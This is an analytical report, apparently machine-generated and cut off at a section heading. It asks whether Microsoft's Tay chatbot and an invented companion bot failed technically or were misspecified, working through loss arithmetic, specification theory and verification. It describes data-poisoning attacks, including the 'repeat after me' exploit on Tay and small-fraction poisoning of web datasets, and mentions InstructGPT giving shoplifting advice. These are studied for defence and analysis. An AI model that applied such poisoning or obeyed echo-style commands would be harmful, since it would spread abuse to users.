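# Whether a learning system that mirrors its environment has failed technically or was wrongly specified

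## The question, and Microsoft's Tay as the example

A learning system is a computer program that develops its behaviour by adjusting to data or feedback. People choose the data and the method of adjustment, and these produce the rules that a programmer would otherwise write by hand. The system's environment is the people, texts and events that supply the data or feedback, and the system mirrors its environment when its outputs show the same pattern.

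Designers usually want a learning system to mirror its environment. A translation program, for example, should put words together as people do. Mirroring becomes a problem when the environment contains something that nobody wanted copied. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, and the tool copied the gender disparity in that hiring by giving lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". The training had worked in the sense that the tool favoured candidates who resembled past hires, but Amazon needed it to favour good candidates.

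When a learning system mirrors its environment, has it broken down, or did its makers ask for the wrong thing? In the first case, engineers would look for a bug, and in the second they would reconsider what they asked the system to do. If the system only reproduced what was already in its data, perhaps the people who supplied the data should answer for it. A much-discussed case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day.

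### Objectives and training data

At the core of a learning system is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The function contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and different settings of the parameters produce different behaviour. The training data are the examples from which the system learns. The objective is a quantity that scores how well the model is doing on them; Rudner and Toner describe the usual kind as an expression that is large when the model performs badly and small when it performs well. Training means changing the parameters a little at a time, over and over, in whichever direction lowers that number. (Some methods use a reward instead, and then training raises it.)

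The standard way to build a chatbot today is to train a program to predict text. As *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) explains, the designers collect a great deal of text, remove the last word from sentences, and have the program predict it from the words before. A program that does this well can hold a conversation by predicting what somebody would say next.

Such an objective doesn't account for politeness or truth. An insult in the data counts as a correct answer, just as a compliment does. The choice of data therefore determines much of what the chatbot will produce, and designers who take their data from the web let strangers make part of that choice. Kenton and colleagues note that very large datasets are expensive to collect and audit, so designers use existing ones that may not capture what they want the model to predict.

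Training can stop before release or continue afterwards with users' messages as data. Microsoft advertised Tay as a chatbot that would keep learning.

### Tay on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The account imitated the chatter of a teenage American girl, and Microsoft aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States. A spokeswoman told CNN (2016) that Tay was for entertainment, though the company also wanted to learn how people talk online and use the findings to "inform future products". Tay's web page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai*, listed anonymised public data as Tay's main data source. The team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" this data and added material from a staff that included improvisational comedians.

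Microsoft also promised that Tay would improve with use. Fortune (2016) reported at launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to fit its replies to each person. One of the developers similarly told BuzzFeed that with more conversation, Tay would speak to people in a "more appropriate" way. Walker (2016) quoted the remark in the magazine *Reason* a day later, when Tay's behavior had already contradicted it.

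For a few hours the exchanges were harmless. Then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), somebody posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan, a message board popular with trolls, and urged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users found that if they told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever they gave it. Others got it to agree with hateful statements in other ways, CNN (2016) reported. The account was soon praising Hitler and abusing feminists. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay denied the Holocaust and used offensive language about a prominent game developer.

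Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours. IEEE Spectrum called the abusive share "a troubling percentage" but gave no figure, and without one nobody can compare the bot's rate of abuse with that of its users. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reports that Tay signed off shortly after midnight on Thursday. Microsoft deleted the offensive tweets, though many survived as screenshots, as AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) noted. On 30 March the company accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, which Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* lists as a second release and shutdown.

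Microsoft gave three explanations of Tay's behaviour in two days. In the first, reproduced by Snopes (2016), it called Tay "a machine learning project" and presented the inappropriate responses as happening "as it learns" and reflecting how people were talking to it. In another, which eWEEK's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* dates to Thursday, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday Peter Lee, corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He still blamed a coordinated attack, but he admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and said Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

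These explanations place the fault first in the early problems of a learning program, then in malicious users, and then in Microsoft's own preparations. Microsoft later classed the incident as data poisoning, which means deliberately feeding a system training data meant to spoil its behaviour. Lee also wrote that the tweets did not represent "how we designed Tay". Nobody would dispute this if "designed" means "intended", but if it means "built", Lee was claiming that Tay had departed from the way it was built, and outsiders can't check this from Microsoft's public statements.

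### What outsiders know about the mechanism

Microsoft wrote some of Tay's responses by hand instead of having Tay learn them. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) describes prepared responses on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014. So Microsoft had anticipated some of the ways a conversation could go wrong.

There is much less information about the learned part. Microsoft identified the training material only as "public data". In its statements to the press, it did not describe the objective or the training method, or say whether a message from one user could change what Tay later wrote to another, or how quickly.

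Even the origin of Tay's "repeat after me" command is uncertain. Repeating a phrase on command requires no learning, and most people who wrote about the incident assumed a programmer had put the command in. Walker called it a poorly conceived piece of programming and distinguished it from Tay's learning. But according to Wikipedia, the public does not know whether Microsoft built the capability in or Tay learned it. The command also does not account for everything Tay said. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" without anyone having dictated that sentence.

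Commentators filled the gap with guesses, often stated as fact. The blog Ftrain said that Tay copied bits of input into a database of stock phrases and rearranged them. Harvard's *Tay*, a case write-up, said that the trolls' tweets were used to train Tay's algorithms without careful filtering, and concluded that Tay "did exactly what she was supposed to do". CNN made a similar inference about the filter, but more cautiously, saying that the cleaning Microsoft described did not seem to apply to new material.

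IEEE Spectrum said that Tay had absorbed some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, and gave an example that comes closer to evidence. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". The reply shows that Tay could compose something offensive without a dictated text, but not where the content came from. Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism appear together in plenty of ordinary public writing, so a program trained only on data from before the launch could have produced the same sentence. Quartz wrote at the time that it was unclear how much Tay had "learned" from the hateful attitudes around it, and that still seems right.

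This uncertainty affects how to classify the case. If the worst tweets were all echoes, Tay's learning played no part in them, and the fault was a careless feature. If they came from data collected before the launch, the cleaning had missed abusive material and the trolls merely drew it out. Tay is the case people usually take it for, a system that learned abuse from its users, only if it was training on the trolls' messages as they arrived. Some of the tweets were certainly echoes, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the rest came from old data or new, so Tay illustrates the problem well but is poor evidence for any answer to it.

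### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In *Building safe artificial intelligence*, a 2018 article for DeepMind's safety researchers, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini distinguished three meanings of "specification" that people confuse. The ideal specification is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not anybody has written it down. The design specification is what they build into the system to get that behaviour. The revealed specification is what the system's behaviour shows it to be doing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the three as wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

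Rudner and Toner illustrate them with a robot that has to move a mug. The designers want the mug in a new place within a certain time, with nothing broken. They give the robot a formula that encourages it to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong location. If the robot sets the mug down so hard that it cracks, it may still have a perfect score, because the formula has no term for cracks. The mismatch is then between wishes and blueprint. If the robot leaves the mug in the wrong location, which the formula does penalise, the mismatch is between blueprint and behaviour.

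Those two mismatches define two kinds of failure. A technical failure occurs when the system's behaviour departs from its design specification. A specification failure occurs when the system meets its design specification but that specification departs from the ideal one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, use similar terms. *Goal Misgeneralization* uses "outer misalignment" for a gap between the ideal and design objectives and "inner misalignment" for a gap between the design and revealed ones. "Technical failure" is broader than inner misalignment because it also includes program crashes.

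How much to include in a design specification is a matter of choice. Rudner and Toner confine the term mainly to the objective, while Kenton and colleagues also include the training algorithm and the environment or data from which the system learns. The broader definition makes more sense for a chatbot trained by prediction, because the objective "predict the next word" doesn't determine any particular behaviour until someone chooses whose words to predict. The narrower definition would exclude Microsoft's choice of public data for Tay, so one could clear the specification of blame just by leaving out the part that mattered. This report therefore uses "design specification" to cover the objective, the data, the training method and any filters.

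Deciding which gap explains a real incident requires facts about the training, not just the behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had adjusted with human ratings to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps the raters had seen few harmful questions, so the model learned "give an informative answer" where the designers meant "give an informative answer to harmless questions". That would be a gap between blueprint and behaviour. But the raters had also been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice, the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault was in the blueprint. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions had been inconsistent, which left the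 case undecided. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general rule that investigators should trace an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction, and should not automatically blame the objective.

### Verification and validation

Engineers make much the same distinction between verification and validation. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed it as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and for verification it is "am I building the product right?" In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification means objective evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation means checking that it does what its users expect in the environment where they will use it.

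A product that fails verification has failed technically. If it passes verification but fails validation, it met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, so the failure is in the specification. NASA warns that such products can force a redesign or even cause a project to fail.

The match is a little loose, because engineers define validation in different ways. In *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), which reproduces advice drafted for NASA's software-checking facility in the 1990s, validation compares the written specification with the customer's needs. In NASA's handbook, it compares the finished product with what its users expect. A product that crashes constantly would fail the handbook's test even if its specification were faultless. Failing validation therefore points to the specification only if the product also passes verification.

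Validation also depends on understanding the environment correctly. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with AI agents, distinguishes a "requirement gap", between what people intend and what they state, from a "model gap", between the conditions engineers assumed and the real ones. Microsoft's Friday apology describes something like a model gap, since the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not the kind Tay met on Twitter. Kenton and colleagues would also count this as misspecification, because their definition includes a designer's failure to decide what the system should do in conditions unlike those of its training.

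AI safety research has since adopted the engineers' scheme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, follows it explicitly. Researchers specify the properties they want, validate that those properties are desirable, build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the same scheme. It may not suit every kind of program, however. *The difference between verification and validation* acknowledges that defining the two terms by specifications makes little sense for climate models, because scientists build them by repeated refinement and no detailed specification exists or could exist. A chatbot trained on other people's conversation may be more like a climate model in this respect than like flight software.

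### A simpler chatbot

Because so much about Tay is unknown, an invented case is easier to reason about. A company releases a chatbot that is supposed to be a friendly companion. Every night, the company trains it further on that day's user messages, with the objective of predicting what a user would say. The chatbot has no filter and no "repeat after me" feature. One per cent of the messages are abusive, or 1,000 on a day with 100,000 messages. The abuse comes from individual rude users, not an organised campaign.

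What does the objective reward? Sort the messages into abusive and civil, and let *q* be the probability that the program gives to an abusive one. A common objective charges the program −ln *p* for each message, where *p* is the probability it gave to the kind of message that in fact came. The average charge is then

L(*q*) = −0.01 ln *q* − 0.99 ln(1 − *q*).

The average penalty is lowest where 0.01/*q* equals 0.99/(1 − *q*), which happens at *q* = 0.01, the true rate of abuse. There it is about 0.056. It rises to about 0.127 for a program that overestimates the rate tenfold (*q* = 0.1), and to about 0.070 for one that underestimates it tenfold (*q* = 0.001). A program that assigns abuse zero probability receives an infinite penalty at the first abusive message. If the chatbot uses the best-scoring probabilities to pick its replies at random, about one reply in a hundred will be abusive.

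By the definitions above, this looks like a specification failure. The company wanted no abuse, but it built a system that rewards a 1% rate of abusive replies, and the chatbot produced that rate. If 5% of its replies had been abusive, it would have departed from its design, which would be a technical failure. But this conclusion depends on premises that some people reject. Someone may hold that the real specification of a friendly chatbot is friendliness, whatever the training code contains, or that a company that trains a chatbot on its users' messages has no grounds for complaint when the chatbot talks like them.

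That leaves four answers. The first is that the chatbot failed technically, because a program meant for friendly conversation does not work if it insults its users. The second is that the specification was wrong, because the chatbot met it but the company had designed the wrong thing. The third is that the chatbot did not fail, and the fault lies with the users who supplied the abuse or the people who chose to expose the chatbot to them. The fourth is that there is no settled answer, because a learned program lacks the kind of specification that it would have to meet or violate.

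## The view that it is a technical failure

People who call Tay's tweets a technical failure usually mean that Tay had a weakness that let the abuse in, and that competent engineers would have found and fixed it. The program need not have crashed, nor its training code have had a bug. Defenders of this view offer independent arguments from computer security, quality assurance and statistics.

### Poisoning

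Microsoft blamed the trolls, but it also described a weakness in the program. In *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot*, Statt summarised Lee's apology as saying that some users had exploited a flaw, and noted that Lee did not explain the vulnerability in detail.

In computer security, a vulnerability is a defect that lets an outsider make a system do something its owner has forbidden. Customers expect the maker to fix it, however malicious the outsider was. If Tay had a vulnerability, Tay was faulty in the same way as a web browser that lets a malicious page read the user's files.

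*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, divides the failures of learning systems into intentional ones, which an adversary causes, and unintentional ones. It lists eleven intentional failures and places Tay under one of them, data poisoning.

Poisoning works because training treats every example alike. Each one moves the parameters a little towards settings that would have predicted it, so anyone who can add examples can push the model in a chosen direction. The attacker doesn't need to see the code, the parameters or the rest of the data. Some attackers only want to ruin the data in general, while others want to cause a particular error. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which is guidance for Microsoft's engineers, gives the example of somebody who submits antivirus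 software as malware so that a detector learns to block it.

Siva Kumar and colleagues' other example of poisoning involves a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug against blood clots, from demographic and other details. Researchers added malicious samples to the training data at a rate of 8%, and the dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. A small share of the data can have such a large effect because the usual penalty for mispredicting a number grows with the square of the error. An example ten times as far from the model's prediction adds a hundred times the penalty, and training will shift the model a long way to reduce it.

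Attackers may need much less than 8%. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, records a case in which researchers found that poisoning 0.01% of a dataset collected from the web could be enough. They also showed that an attacker might do this by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to.

The warfarin model is a clear technical failure. Its designers chose real patients' records as the data and the attacker added other data, so the model departed from its design as well as from what its designers hoped for. Each patient also has a right dose, whatever the data contain, so learning faithfully from its environment does not excuse the poisoned model's errors.

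Tay may belong in the same class. Siva Kumar and colleagues state that Microsoft trained Tay on a fraction of its past conversations, and that this tainted the later ones. If they are right, Tay did learn from the trolls, which the public evidence from 2016 does not settle. But the only source they cite for Tay is Lee's apology, which does not describe the training. Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft and may have known more than they cited.

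Later documents repeat the account without adding to it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) presents it as a framework for security teams. According to the "Tay Poisoning" entry on the matrix's *Case Studies Page*, Tay used its interactions as training data, and average Twitter users coordinated to exploit this feedback loop. The entry's two sources are Lee's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article. *Subverting AI's Intellect*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, also gives Tay as a real-world case of poisoning.

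### Filters and tests

Poor quality assurance is one reason to call Tay a technical failure. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft apparently had no automated filters for specific terms, including racist labels and common expletives. A list of forbidden words is crude but easy to add, and it would have stopped some of the worst tweets whether Tay had learned them or was only echoing them. Engineers also had years of experience with bots that echo people. Fortune compared Tay with SmarterChild, an earlier chatbot that repeated users' statements to keep them talking.

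The "repeat after me" command looks even more like an ordinary mistake. Whether a programmer put it in or Tay learned it, a tester who typed the phrase before the launch would have found it. A critique of Tay's design, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, called it a gross oversight to assume users would only be polite, especially on Twitter.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also have a category for this, incomplete testing, in which nobody tried the system in the realistic conditions it would meet. In their example, people who defend image-recognition systems worry about an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign, and forget that the wind may knock the sign down. Trolls are arguably an ordinary condition on Twitter, as wind is on a road. The paper classes incomplete testing as an unintentional failure, so on this reading Tay would move there from the intentional failures.

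By 2019 Microsoft had made the lesson part of its routine guidance. Marshall and colleagues tell the company's engineers to ask what trolling of their product would look like, and how they handle "properly formatted but overtly biased data, such as from trolls". They recommend checking daily whether the training data have shifted, removing suspicious samples, and leaving out examples that make the model worse. They also ask whether the team could restore an earlier version of the model. A team that had worked through these questions before releasing Tay would probably have changed something.

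It would be unfair to hold the 2016 team to that whole list, though. Marshall and colleagues call poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, partly because standard ways to detect and counter it did not exist. The complaint about word filters and the echo command is stronger, since addressing them needed no new research.

It is less clear whether any of this makes the failure technical, because engineers use "defect" for two different things. Suppose Microsoft had built a filter for slurs, and a coding mistake let echoed messages bypass it. Tay would then have departed from its design specification, which includes its filters. If nobody had designed such a filter, Tay worked as designed, but the design lacked something its makers wanted. Most engineers would call both programs defective, but only the first is a technical failure in the strict sense.

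Tay's hand-written replies on sensitive subjects show that it had some safeguards, but Fortune's report suggests that nobody had built a general one. The argument from quality assurance makes a good case that Microsoft was careless, but a weaker one that Tay departed from its design.

### An unrepresentative sample

Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like young Americans chatting with friends. Messages from an organised campaign are a poor sample of how that group talks, just as a telephone poll is a poor sample of voters if one party's activists answer most of the calls. On this argument, Tay made an error because its training data gave it a wrong estimate of how people talk, even if it calculated that estimate correctly.

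The invented companion chatbot from the previous section makes the argument precise. The company trains it every night on that day's messages, and 1% of what ordinary users send is abusive. Now suppose that trolls organise a campaign. They send 20% of all messages, and 90% of theirs are abusive. The share of abuse that the chatbot meets is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.188,

or 18.8%. The campaign supplies about 96% of that abuse. If the chatbot learns its data well and picks replies at random from what it has learned, nearly one reply in five will be abusive.

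As an estimate of ordinary users, 18.8% is too high by a factor of almost nineteen. As a copy of the messages that arrived, it is exactly right. The penalty used in training shows the conflict:

| Probability the chatbot gives to abuse | Average penalty on all messages received | Average penalty on ordinary users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.874 | 0.056 |
| 18.8% | 0.483 | 0.223 |

Training uses the middle column because the program receives all the messages, with no labels to identify those from the campaign. Training therefore moves the chatbot from the correct estimate of ordinary users towards the wrong one.

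Collecting more messages would not help, because it would only make the company more certain of the wrong rate. In a random sample of 100,000 messages from this mixture, chance would typically shift the measured rate by about 0.12 percentage points, while the campaign shifts it by 17.8.

A smaller case fits this pattern better than Tay does, because its developer could see how it happened. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes Bot or Not?, an online game whose bot reused phrases it had learned from people. After the game became popular on Reddit, its developer, Garvan, typed "hi" to the bot and got a racial slur in reply. Garvan looked through the comments and found that "a handful of people" had sent the bot many racist messages. Removing the slurs at least partly fixed the problem. But Garvan blamed developers and thought the machine-learning community, including Microsoft, had become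 so taken with data that it forgot where data come from.

The statistical argument seems to be the best of the three. It gives a quantity that the system got wrong, the size of the error, and a reason why flawless training code doesn't rule out a technical failure. Its weak point is the phrase "ordinary users", since the design may not have mentioned them. If the company had told its engineers to train only on a representative sample, and the sampling went wrong, then the chatbot would have departed from its design. But in the invented case, the company built a system that trains on every message and counts each one equally.

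The designers chose that weighting, and another would have given a different answer. Suppose the trolls make up 1% of accounts but send 20% of the messages. If the company gave every account equal weight, the measured rate of abuse would be 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01, about 1.9%. So most of the error comes from a rule the designers wrote, which makes it look like a fault in the specification after all.

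### Tay's labels in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI systems, and Tay is its sixth incident. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed a scheme for finding the technical causes of such incidents from the outside. Annotators record what the system was for, how it probably worked, and what probably went wrong, using similar incidents and expert knowledge to fill the gaps. They mark each label "known" or "potential".

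In one of their examples, Facebook translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested the man who had posted it. The news reports make clear that the system's goal was translation. The annotators used expert knowledge of translation systems to infer causes such as limited training data. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only potential, and the average incident had nearly four technical causes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that annotators had applied the scheme to 188 of more than 750 incidents. The editors regard some uncertainty about causes as unavoidable because public reports leave out so much technical detail.

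The scheme does not settle Tay's case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, as it stood in 2024, named the scheme among those applied to Tay but displayed none of its labels. A label might not have settled the matter anyway, because Pittaras and McGregor count problems in a system's design and specifications as technical failures, and their term therefore covers both categories in dispute here. AI Incident Database's *GMF* lists "generalization failure" as the most common of the technical failures that annotators marked as known, with 68 incidents.

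The entry does show labels from other schemes, including one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University that classifies incidents as problems of specification, robustness or assurance. A specification problem means that the system's behaviour did not match the designer's true intentions, a robustness problem means that its environment or inputs made it unsafe, and an assurance problem means that people could not adequately monitor or control it. The annotators chose all three for Tay.

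A machine assigned another set of labels, including whether a human or the AI was the main cause and whether the outcome was intentional. These labels are not evidence for any view, since the English copy of the entry has "AI" and "Unintentional" while the Japanese copy, AI Incident Database's *インシデント 6*, has "Human" and "Intentional".

### Attackers who break no rules

Siva Kumar and colleagues state the security argument most carefully, but their own analysis weakens it. For each attack, they ask whether the attacker violates the usual technical limits on access. For poisoning they answer no: "Technologically, it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system". People who wanted to corrupt Tay needed only a Twitter account, and sent it messages through the same channel as everyone else. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the same answer for seven of their eleven intentional failures.

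This is hard to reconcile with another part of their classification. They say that poisoning compromises a system's integrity, which they define as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify it. Yet they call the person who poisons a system like Tay an "authorized attacker", and Microsoft had invited the public to make Tay smarter by talking to it. By that definition, Tay's integrity was never breached. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes an adversary who modifies the data or its labels after getting into the system or its supply chain, which fits the expired web domains better than it fits Tay.

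A defender can reply that an attack doesn't have to break any access rules. Marshall and colleagues compare indiscriminate poisoning to a denial-of-service attack by properly logged-in users. If registered customers flood a ticket website with requests and it collapses, the website has failed technically, even though every request was legitimate. The reply is correct about access rules, but the comparison with Tay is limited. The website has stopped selling tickets, whereas Tay, if the poisoning account is right, went on learning from its users as Microsoft had advertised.

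Another problem with letting the attacker decide the classification is that two identical programs can be classed differently only because the people who wrote to them had different motives. Suppose a second company's chatbot has no trolls, only an unusually rude public that sends 18.8% abuse. If it receives exactly the same messages in the same order as the first company's chatbot, the two programs will end up with the same parameters. Siva Kumar and colleagues would class the first case as an intentional failure, but the second could only be an unintentional one, which they define as "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

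Motives could matter technically if the design included a component for detecting them. The first chatbot's detector would then have failed by missing a campaign, whereas the second chatbot faced no campaign. But neither company built such a detector, and it would have been hard to build. Microsoft tells security engineers that learning models are largely unable to distinguish malicious input from harmless but unusual data.

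One shouldn't rely too much on the phrase "formally correct", because the definition doesn't fit every example Siva Kumar and colleagues give. It fits a system that earns its reward in an unintended way, but not the two programs that learned to avoid lava in a simulation and then failed to avoid it after researchers moved it slightly. Nothing about that result was correct, and Siva Kumar and colleagues attribute it to a change of environment.

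The lava example suggests a version of the technical view that might fit Tay. Perhaps Tay's cleaned data taught it to answer ordinary questions harmlessly, and hostile questions then drew out answers unlike anything in that data, without Tay learning from the trolls. If so, the fault was in how its training carried over to new conditions, which would be a technical failure in the strict sense, with no poisoning involved. Outsiders would need Tay's training data and logs to check this.

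### When nobody attacks

Without the campaign, 1% of the messages the companion chatbot receives are abusive, and so are about 1% of its replies. The security argument doesn't apply because there is no attack, and the statistical argument fails because 1% is the correct figure for ordinary users. Even during the campaign, the statistical argument explained only the 17.8 percentage points that the trolls added. The remaining percentage point was an accurate estimate for ordinary users, and the company didn't want those abusive replies either.

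Quality assurance can still detect abusive replies. If one reply in a hundred is abusive, a tester who reads 300 randomly chosen replies has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading them takes perhaps an afternoon, so a company that skips this test has been careless.

But the tester has to judge the reply against some standard. If the company wrote that the chatbot shall not insult its users, the chatbot fails verification in NASA's sense, and an engineer could fairly call that a technical failure. By Ortega and Maini's definitions, it is a technical failure only if the requirement was built into the objective, the data or the filters, because until then it is still a wish. If the company wrote no such requirement, the tester has found one that somebody should have added to the design.

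## The view that it is a specification failure

Many researchers in AI alignment would say that this missing requirement is the only fault. In their view, training made the companion chatbot good at the task the company gave it, but the task was the wrong one, so an engineer won't find the fault by searching the code for a bug. Their case rests on the mathematics of prediction, which determines what a perfect learner would do, and not only on the company's dislike of the result.

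### Why the best predictor is a copy

The earlier calculation for the companion chatbot divided messages into abusive and civil. The general version treats every possible message separately. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of users' messages that consist of message *x*, and let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to it. The penalty for each message is −ln *Q*(*x*), as before, so the average penalty is

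L = −Σ *P*(*x*) ln *Q*(*x*),

where Σ means adding up over all messages. Adding and subtracting Σ *P*(*x*) ln *P*(*x*) splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ *P*(*x*) ln *P*(*x*) + Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

The part before the plus sign is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the users are. It doesn't contain *Q*, so training cannot change it. The part after the plus sign is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true shares.

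The divergence is never negative, because ln *t* is at most *t* − 1. Setting *t* = *Q*/*P* shows that the sum of *P* ln(*Q*/*P*), which is the divergence with its sign reversed, is at most zero. The sum equals zero only when *Q* = *P* for every message, so the model with the lowest possible penalty is an exact copy of the data. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a paper on language models and grammars, states as a proposition that a setting of the parameters minimises the prediction loss if and only if it minimises the divergence.

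In the running example, the entropy is 0.056. A chatbot that assigns abuse a probability of 10% has an average penalty of 0.127, and training can remove only the 0.071 that is divergence. After that, the chatbot sends about 10,000 abusive replies in a million, give or take about 100 by chance, even though nobody attacked it and its code has no bug.

Technical faults can still occur, and they show up as divergence. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) splits the divergence that remains after training into an error from imperfect optimisation and an error from the limits of the model, which may have no setting that copies the data exactly. Engineers can work on both. But suppose an early version of the chatbot produces abuse at a rate of 0.1%, which is lower than the rate in the data. Its divergence is 0.014, and removing that error raises the rate of abuse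 tenfold. This is awkward for anyone who calls the abuse a technical failure, because engineering that is better by the design's own standard produces more of it.

According to *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how such models work, this objective is attractive partly because designers can evaluate it using only samples of the data, without having to define good conversation.

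The argument assumes that the chatbot picks its replies at random according to the learned probabilities. A chatbot that always gave the likeliest reply might almost never be abusive, because abuse is rare, though it might still answer an insult with an insult if users usually do. But the company also designed the rule for picking replies, so the fault is still in the specification.

### A penalty for abuse

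If the objective is at fault, changing it should change the behaviour of a perfect learner. Suppose the company adds a penalty of λ times the rate of abuse, where λ is a number it chooses. The new objective is

J(*q*) = −0.01 ln *q* − 0.99 ln(1 − *q*) + λ*q*.

At the lowest point the slope is zero:

−0.01/*q* + 0.99/(1 − *q*) + λ = 0, so λ = 0.01/*q* − 0.99/(1 − *q*).

To bring the best rate down to 0.1%, the company puts *q* = 0.001 into this formula and gets λ = 10 − 0.991, or about 9.01. Other values of λ give other rates:

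| λ | Rate of abuse that scores best | Average prediction penalty at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.058 |
| 9.01 | 0.1% | 0.070 |
| 99.01 | 0.01% | 0.092 |

The users, the messages and the learning procedure are the same in every row, so the perfect learner's behaviour changes only because λ does. The chatbot predicts slightly less accurately as it becomes more polite, and the company decides how much accuracy to give up when it chooses λ. It had already made that decision, without noticing, when it left λ at zero.

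No finite λ reduces the rate to zero, because a model that gives abuse zero probability still incurs an infinite loss on the abusive messages in its training data. A company that wants no abuse at all has to stop rewarding the prediction of those messages, for instance by deleting them. Deletion can also replace the penalty. If a filter removes nine-tenths of the abusive messages before training, the remaining share is 0.001/0.991, again about 0.1%. In this example, the remedy is to change the specification, through either the formula or the training data.

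*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar change to real models. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model learned by ordinary prediction. For another, the researchers kept the offensive sentences in the training data but used a program that detects toxic comments to score every sentence, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict sentences together with their markers, and when it generated text, the researchers started it with the "good" marker. Its writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for the model trained by ordinary prediction. These scores are a classifier's estimates of the probability that a text is toxic, not rates of abuse, but the size of the drop is close to that in the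 invented example.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used a method closer to the λ penalty. They identified the tokens in the training data that contributed most to toxic output, up to 2% of the total, and reversed the sign of the objective for those tokens, so that training penalized the model for predicting them. Toxicity fell up to tenfold. In the running example, this method would push the best rate to zero, because it penalizes predicting abuse instead of rewarding it. Deleting data worked much less well for them than it does in the arithmetic above. When they used a standard method to find the most harmful training examples and removed half of the whole dataset, toxicity fell by only a third. They attribute this to the method's failure to identify the examples that mattered.

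Designers who correct a specification by adding a penalty for abuse can get the new specification wrong too, because the penalty depends on a measure of abuse that may be flawed. Korbak and colleagues graded their models with the same toxicity detector that had guided the training, so the models could have improved partly by getting better at satisfying the detector. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where a system improves on an added measure at the expense of its main task or other requirements. For example, a companion chatbot might avoid abuse by refusing to discuss anything that people get angry about. Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers that measured some additional requirement, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them the researchers tried to improve the measure,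 but only 48 papers examined how this affected other measures.

### Three places for a mistake

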